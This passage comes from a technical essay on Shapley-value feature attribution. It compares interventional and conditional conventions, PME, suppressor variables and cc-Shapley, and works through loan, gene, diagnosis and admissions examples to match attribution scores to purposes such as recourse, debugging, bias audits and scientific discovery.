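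In practice, one also cannot simply use PME to explain a single prediction, such as a loan applicant's score. Herin and colleagues define PME for games in which worths are never negative and adding a player never lowers a coalition's worth. Explained variance meets these conditions, but a single prediction often does not. In the bicycle example, learning that it is winter lowers the expected number of rentals.

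### Fixing inputs and ranking them

Engineers avoid part of the dispute by first stating what they will use the indices for. One use, factor fixing, is to find inputs they can set to a constant without affecting the results, which simplifies the simulation. Another, factor prioritization, is to find the inputs whose uncertainty is most worth reducing, for example by taking better measurements.

An unused input can be a high priority for measurement. In the case $Y = X_1$ with a correlation of 0.8, suppose that $X_1$ is expensive to measure and $X_2$ is cheap. Measuring $X_2$ would remove 64% of the output's variance, which is its first-order index. An engineer relying on PME would overlook $X_2$ because its PME is zero, and the Shapley effect of 32% would understate its value by half. Herin and colleagues acknowledge that credit for correlations can be useful in this setting, but they still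 recommend PME for both fixing and prioritization, and Shapley effects for exploring a model more generally. An engineer choosing a single input to measure can use the first-order index directly.

Foucault and colleagues compared Shapley effects and PME on software that estimates the radiation dose to a patient's organs during a CT scan. The eight inputs included the patient's age, the scanned area and the machine's settings, and some of the inputs depend on one another. The researchers wanted to find the most influential uncertain inputs before estimating cancer risks from childhood scans. They concluded that the methods are complementary and that PME ranked the inputs more clearly. A clearer ranking is easier to act on, but it doesn't necessarily better identify which measurement would reduce the uncertainty most.

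Iooss and Prieur recommend Shapley effects for factor fixing, although PME seems the better fit because it gives zero to inputs that the simulation can do without. The disagreement comes largely from two meanings of "fixing". Iooss and Prieur fix an input and then draw the others from their distribution given its value, as in the conditional convention. Fixing $X_2$ in this way reduces the variance of $Y = X_1$ from 1 to 0.36. But if an engineer replaces $X_2$ with a constant in the program and leaves the other inputs alone, no output changes.

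A Shapley effect close to zero is reassuring under both meanings. With $d$ inputs, an input comes first in $1/d$ of the orders and last in another $1/d$, and its contributions are never negative, so its first-order and total indices are each at most $d$ times its Shapley effect. A large Shapley effect is less informative, because the input might be essential to the program or, like $X_2$, absent from it.

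## Explaining the model and explaining the world

Engineers settle part of the dispute by first deciding what they will use a measure for, and in 2020 Chen and colleagues proposed a similar approach for machine-learning models. They recommend the interventional convention for learning how a particular model behaves, because its scores are "true to the model", and the conditional convention for learning about the process that produced the data, because its scores are "true to the data". They support each recommendation with an experiment. Chen and colleagues think each convention is meaningful in the right setting, whereas Kumar and colleagues had called the choice between them a catch-22.

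### Lowering the predicted risk of default

In the first experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, to predict whether applicants would default. In such a model, the log odds of default (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of repayment) are a weighted sum of the features.

They ranked each applicant's features by score, once under each convention. They then imagined the applicant changing up to ten features to their average values, one at a time from the top of the ranking. The predicted log odds of default fell much further with the interventional ranking.

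Suppose, for example, that the log odds equal $x_2$, and an unused feature $X_1$ has a correlation of 0.8 with $X_2$. For an applicant with $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$, the conditional scores are 0.8 and 0.2, as in the earlier section on linear models. An applicant who follows these scores changes $X_1$ first, which has no effect on the log odds. The interventional scores are 0 and 1, so an applicant who follows them changes $X_2$ first and lowers the log odds by 1.

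The interventional ranking was guaranteed to do at least as well as any other at every step of this experiment, because in a linear model a feature's interventional score is exactly how far the output falls when someone sets the feature to its mean. The experiment illustrates well what interventional scores measure, but it isn't independent evidence that they help applicants.

It also tests only changes to the form, not changes in the applicant's life. One of the features was age, which an applicant can't actually change to the average.

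### Finding 40 genes among 1,000

For the second experiment, Chen and colleagues used gene activity data from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of the activity levels of 40 genes chosen at random from 1,000, plus noise, so they knew which genes affected the response. They then fitted a Lasso model to predict the response, computed scores for many patients and ranked the genes by their average absolute score.

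The causal genes appeared earlier in both rankings than they would in a random list. At each position, though, more of the 40 had appeared in the conditional ranking than in the interventional one.

This happens because Lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. If it drops the causal gene, that gene gets an interventional score of zero, the same as hundreds of irrelevant genes. The conditional convention gives the causal gene part of the credit for the gene that Lasso kept, so it ranks higher. A biologist choosing genes for further tests cares little about which of several equally good models the software fit. Chen and colleagues conclude that the dummy axiom is not always desirable.

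They then got a similar benefit while keeping interventional scores, by replacing Lasso with an Elastic Net. An Elastic Net penalizes the squares of the coefficients as well as their absolute sizes, so it tends to share weight among correlated features. With interventional scores, the Elastic Net recovered more causal genes than Lasso did and performed about as well as Lasso with conditional scores.

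Suppose two genes, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are identical. If Lasso returns the model $x_1$, each gene's conditional score is half of $x_1$'s deviation from its mean. If an Elastic Net returns $\tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2$, each gene's interventional score is also half that deviation. The analyst can therefore split the credit between the genes either when fitting the model or when explaining it. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop.

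The gene experiment is better evidence than the loan experiment, because neither convention was certain to perform better. However, its conditions were favourable, since every causal gene acted directly on the response and the response affected no gene. Conditional scores also give credit to the non-causal neighbours of a causal gene, so a high score identifies a group worth testing but not which of its genes is causal.

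The phrase "true to the data" also needs a qualification, since a conditional score still divides up the model's output. If the model is the best possible predictor, so that $f(X) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[Y \mid X_S\big] \quad \text{for every } S,$$

and the scores divide up the expected outcome itself. But if a model returned 7 for every patient, every gene would score zero, however strongly it affected the response.

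### Suppressor variables

Even with a perfect model, conditional scores can mislead someone who wants to learn about the outcome, because of suppressor variables. These variables have no statistical relationship with the target but help a model remove noise from another feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two features, and *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) suggests a medical setting.

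Suppose a disease raises the level of a blood marker, and men have a higher baseline than women. Let $Z$ be 1 for people with the disease and −1 for people without it, and let $H$ be 1 for men and −1 for women. Half of each sex has the disease. The marker reading is $M = Z + H$.

A reading of 0 could come from a woman with the disease or a man without it, so the reading alone is not enough for a diagnosis. The model $f(m, h) = m - h$ subtracts the baseline and is always right. Its average output is 0, and the scores are as follows.

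| Person | Reading | Output | Interventional: marker, sex | Conditional: marker, sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman with the disease | 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | ½, ½ |
| Man with the disease | 2 | 1 | 2, −1 | 1, 0 |
| Woman without it | −2 | −1 | −2, 1 | −1, 0 |
| Man without it | 0 | −1 | 0, −1 | −½, −½ |

For the woman with the disease, the interventional convention gives all the credit to her sex and none to the marker, because her reading is exactly average. The conditional convention splits the credit equally. A doctor might wrongly conclude from either result that women are more likely to have this disease.

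Sex gets conditional credit because it adds information to the reading. Learning only that the patient is a woman leaves the expected output at 0, but once the doctor knows that the reading is 0, learning her sex determines the diagnosis. The conditional score therefore accurately describes how the pieces of information combine, but it doesn't measure how sex relates to the disease.

### Which methods credit a suppressor

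*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives the scores that many methods give in a similar problem with normally distributed noise. Both kinds of SHAP score credit the suppressor. So do the model's coefficients, permutation importance, integrated gradients, partial dependence plots (which show the average output as one input varies) and LIME, which fits a simple linear model near the explained input. Counterfactual explanations, which give the smallest change that would alter the decision, also change the suppressor.

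The methods that gave the suppressor a score of zero included Pattern, which measures the covariance between a feature and the model's output, FIRM, which measures how much the expected output varies with the feature, and a Shapley method that divides R-squared using the coefficients of the full model. The last is Hoffman's measure from the previous section under another name. When Wilming and colleagues refitted the model for each set of features, the suppressor got a nonzero score again.

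A feature can help predict a model's output even if the model doesn't use it, as race does in the loan example. The diagnostic model, however, must use the suppressor, sex, even though sex does not help predict the model's output by itself.

| Measure | Race in the loan model | Sex in the diagnostic model |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional score | Zero | Nonzero |
| Conditional score | Nonzero | Nonzero for some patients |
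| Covariance with the output (Pattern) | Nonzero | Zero |
| Coefficient times correlation with the target (Hoffman) | Zero | Zero |

Hoffman's measure gives zero in both cases, but for different reasons, so its zero doesn't reveal whether the model uses the feature.

Wilming and colleagues also ran a benchmark in the paper that suggested the medical setting. They trained linear classifiers on 100 generated datasets of 1,000 small images, in which one pattern of pixels depended on the image's class and a second, partly overlapping pattern did not. They then checked whether each method ranked the class-related pixels above the others. When the signal was strongest, Pattern and FIRM were almost perfect, while LIME and permutation importance levelled off at an AUC of about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. SHAP, in a mode that takes account of correlations, was in between.

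This benchmark counts a pixel as important only if it is statistically related to the class. A method based on covariance was bound to do well on linear data of this kind, much as the interventional ranking was in the loan experiment. The results show that common methods don't reliably detect association with the target, but those methods may still describe the classifier correctly.

### Claims about the target

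Haufe and colleagues propose a "statistical association property", which an attribution method has if a nonzero score always means that the feature is statistically related to the target. They argue that people rely on this property, often without noticing, whenever they use scores to check a model against expert knowledge, discover new relationships or choose what to change in the world. Most popular methods lack the property, so their scores cannot support these uses.

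Haufe and colleagues give the example of a medical condition that causes a symptom. A model might use the symptom to predict the condition, and treating the symptom would then lower the predicted risk without curing the condition. They consider it irresponsible to recommend such treatment based on scores that explain only the model's output.

Their argument also matters for bias audits. In the diagnostic example, an auditor would find large interventional scores for sex, even though the model's output is statistically independent of sex. If a regulator therefore banned sex as an input, the ban would create the disparity that the auditor was worried about. The best prediction from the reading alone is 1 for a reading of 2, 0 for a reading of 0 and −1 for a reading of −2. Men's average output would then be 0.5 and women's −0.5, although the disease is equally common in both.

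But the diagnostic model does use sex. If a clerk enters "man" for the woman with the disease, the output changes from 1 to −1 and the hospital misses her diagnosis. A developer who deleted the column because sex is unrelated to the disease would break the model, and a nonzero interventional score is the right warning against doing so.

Haufe and colleagues answer that such examples make it unclear what "using a feature" means, because if something in the world changed the suppressor, the other feature would change with it and the output would stay the same. That is true, but changing the sex entry alone changes the output, so the program uses it. They also accept that a developer who wants to remove unused columns needs a different answer from a regulator checking for discrimination or a doctor checking for biological relevance. So the statistical association property is a sensible requirement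 for claims about the target, but there is no reason to impose it on claims about the program.

This property can also be too strict for claims about the target. A method that has it must give zero to both coins in the earlier example, although together they determine the outcome.

### Observing a feature but setting its context

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, try to keep the information in combinations of features without crediting suppressors. They trace the credit given to suppressors to conditioning on a common effect, or "collider". Their example of an informative combination is the product of two independent variables that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. It does not quite work, because learning either variable alone changes the expected product by ¼.

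In their main example, a patient eats breakfast before a glucose test. Carbohydrates and diabetes both raise the reading:

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U,$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate eaten, $Y$ is 1 if the patient has diabetes, and $U$ is noise with a standard deviation of 10. Fifteen percent of patients have diabetes, and breakfast has nothing to do with who has it.

Suppose the reading is 133. If the patient ate 20 grams, the expected reading is 93 without diabetes and 133 with it, so diabetes is almost certain. If the patient ate 120 grams, the expected reading is 133 without diabetes, so diabetes is very unlikely. Once the reading is known, a large breakfast lowers the probability of diabetes because it explains the high glucose. The ordinary Shapley value averages over coalitions that include the reading, so it makes a large breakfast look protective.

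Martin and Haufe's remedy treats the feature they are scoring differently from the features that form its context. They observe the feature but set the context by intervention. The contribution of feature $j$ to the coalition $S$ becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y \mid X_j = x_j,\, do(X_S = x_S)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big],$$

and the cc-Shapley value averages these contributions with the usual Shapley weights. The "cc" stands for "causal context". Here $do$ refers to a change in the world. If someone forced the patient's glucose to 133, the reading would no longer reveal anything about diabetes or breakfast, so breakfast would add nothing. Its cc-Shapley value is zero. Martin and Haufe prove that the same holds for any feature that the causal diagram separates from the target. They also report that causal Shapley values still give breakfast a misleading negative score, because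 those values explain a model that uses breakfast.

For the woman with the disease in the marker example, cc-Shapley gives sex a score of 0. The marker adds 0 by itself, because her reading is ambiguous, and 1 after an intervention sets her sex, so its score is the average, ½. The two scores add up to ½, but the difference to explain is 1, so cc-Shapley violates efficiency, at least in this case. Its formula also contains the target $Y$ rather than the model $f$, so it cannot show whether a model uses a feature.

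Martin and Haufe first studied 3,000 randomly generated linear causal models with eight features each. They measured how strongly one feature predicted the target by itself, and how this changed when they added a second feature as context. When the second feature was mainly a common effect, observing it often changed the first feature's coefficient considerably, but intervening on it left the coefficient the same. An algorithm inferred the causal diagrams from the data, which was possible because the simulations were linear and their noise was not normally distributed.

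In a simulated diabetes dataset, ordinary Shapley values made a high body mass index look protective, because body mass index and diabetes both affected two blood sugar measurements. The cc-Shapley values restored the expected direction.

Martin and Haufe also used real measurements of proteins in cells to predict the level of the protein PKA. Another protein, PKC, had a slight positive association with PKA. PKC's ordinary scores were mixed or negative, while its cc-Shapley values stayed slightly positive. The correct score for PKC is unknown, so this result is weaker evidence than the simulations.

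The method requires a causal diagram that is known or can be inferred, with no hidden common causes. It also requires fitting two models for each feature in each possible context, which becomes impractical as the number of features grows.

### Matching the score to the purpose

Chen and colleagues were right that the purpose matters, but two slogans don't cover all the purposes. In the table below, "recourse" means telling someone how to get a different decision. Bias audits have two rows because an auditor may be enforcing a ban on an attribute or looking for proxies. As Raskutti and colleagues point out, the value function determines what a zero means, and even for a given value function, a zero can result from contributions that cancel out.

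| Purpose | Question | Fitting convention | A zero score | A nonzero score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recourse | What could this person change to get a different result? | Interventional for entries on a form, causal Shapley values for changes in the person's life | Does not show that changing the feature would have no effect | Shows that the feature has an effect of the chosen kind, but not that a particular change would help or would alter the real outcome |
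| Debugging | Which columns does the program use? | Interventional | Fits an unused feature but does not prove it is unused | Shows that the program uses the column, perhaps only on off-distribution inputs, but not that the column is related to the target |
| Bias audit for a ban | Does the program use the protected attribute? | Interventional | Fits compliance but does not prove it, and does not rule out proxies | Shows use, but not that the groups get different results |
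| Bias audit for proxies | Does the attribute carry information about the output? | Conditional | Does not show that the groups get the same results | Shows that the attribute is informative, alone or with other features, but not that the program uses it |
| Scientific discovery | Which variables are related to the outcome? | Conditional, with an accurate model | Does not show that the variable is unrelated to the outcome | Gives a lead to test, but the variable may be a proxy or a suppressor and need not be a cause |

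For some rows, a direct test, such as changing one input or comparing the groups' average results, is better than either score.

The warning about zeros matters in practice. *Shapley Residuals*, by Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, describes an admissions rule based only on gender and department. The variable $g$ is 1 for women and −1 for men, and $d$ is 1 for one department and −1 for the other. The two features are independent, and each is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The rule computes $g + d - 2dg$ and admits applicants whose result is positive.

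A woman who applies to department 1 gets 0 and is rejected, while a man who applies there gets 2 and is admitted. Yet both of her features score zero. Gender raises the expected result from 0 to 1 if it comes first and lowers it from 1 to 0 if it comes second, so the two effects cancel. An auditor who saw only her scores would miss the discrimination. Both conventions give the same scores here because the features are independent.

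### Do people get the explanations they want?

In their 2020 paper, Kumar and colleagues doubt that choosing the right convention would be enough. They consider three reasons for wanting an explanation, taken from the legal scholars Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas. People may feel that respect for a person requires an explanation, want to know how to get a different result, or want to judge whether a model's rules are justified.

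The first reason calls for something people would recognize as an explanation. Social science research suggests that people prefer causes that were necessary for an outcome. Kumar and colleagues use the example of a beetle whose wings grow long at a certain temperature if it has either of two mutations. If a beetle has both mutations, people would cite the temperature, because neither mutation was necessary. Shapley values divide the credit among the temperature and both mutations.

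That objection seems a little overstated for this example. If each factor is present half the time, independently of the others, the temperature gets $\tfrac{11}{24}$ and each mutation gets $\tfrac1{12}$. The ranking matches people's preference, although the mutations still get some credit.

Their objection about guidance is stronger. Suppose a score is $2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The average score is 0 and someone with $x = 1$ scores 2, so the feature's Shapley value for that person is 2. Raising $x$ further would lower their score, because 2 is the maximum, but they might conclude from the positive Shapley value that it would help.

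The later paper on residuals makes a similar point about models with several features. Suppose three independent features have mean 0 and the input being explained is all ones. The models $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ and $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$ both return 3, and every feature scores 1 in both. Raising $x_2$ by 1 adds 1 to the first output and 2 to the second. Learning the effect of a particular change requires running the model with that change.

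Kumar and colleagues list questions that data scientists might want to answer when judging whether a model is acceptable. Did someone make a mistake in preparing a feature? Does the model rely on accidental patterns in its training data, or have inappropriate biases? Would accuracy improve without a certain feature? Shapley values may help them decide where to look, but don't provide direct answers to any of these questions.

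These scores may also encourage people to see what they expect. Kumar and colleagues cite fieldwork at a company where managers judged a model useful because its most important features matched their business intuition. Another study found no evidence that SHAP helped users assess whether predictions were correct. These studies were not designed to compare the two conventions, so they don't support either one. They suggest that a mathematically correct score can fail in practice. Kumar and colleagues recommend developing methods for specific uses.

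### What to report

In the loan example, an applicant's race has a Shapley value of 0 under one convention and 8.3 under the other. Sarpong and Commey therefore call a Shapley value "underdetermined" when a researcher reports it without naming the value function. Their 2026 checklist for attribution studies has ten items. One is to state whether the value function is interventional, conditional or based on a single reference input. Others are to report the output being explained, how the features are defined and grouped, the reference data, the sampling uncertainty and the known ways the method can fail in that setting.

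They also list claims in published studies that do not follow from attribution scores without further assumptions. One is that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by that feature's score. In the loan example, income has an interventional score of 20, but one extra unit of income adds only 1 to the prediction.

For tabular models, Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting interventional TreeSHAP by default and discussing "conditional TreeSHAP" when the dependence between features is meaningful, as when one column is a function of another. The default is sound for explaining a program, but the advice about conditional TreeSHAP is risky because the TreeSHAP mode often called conditional is the path-dependent one, which follows neither the interventional nor the conditional convention. A study that reports conditional scores should name its estimation method and list every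 column that counted as a player, including the unused ones.
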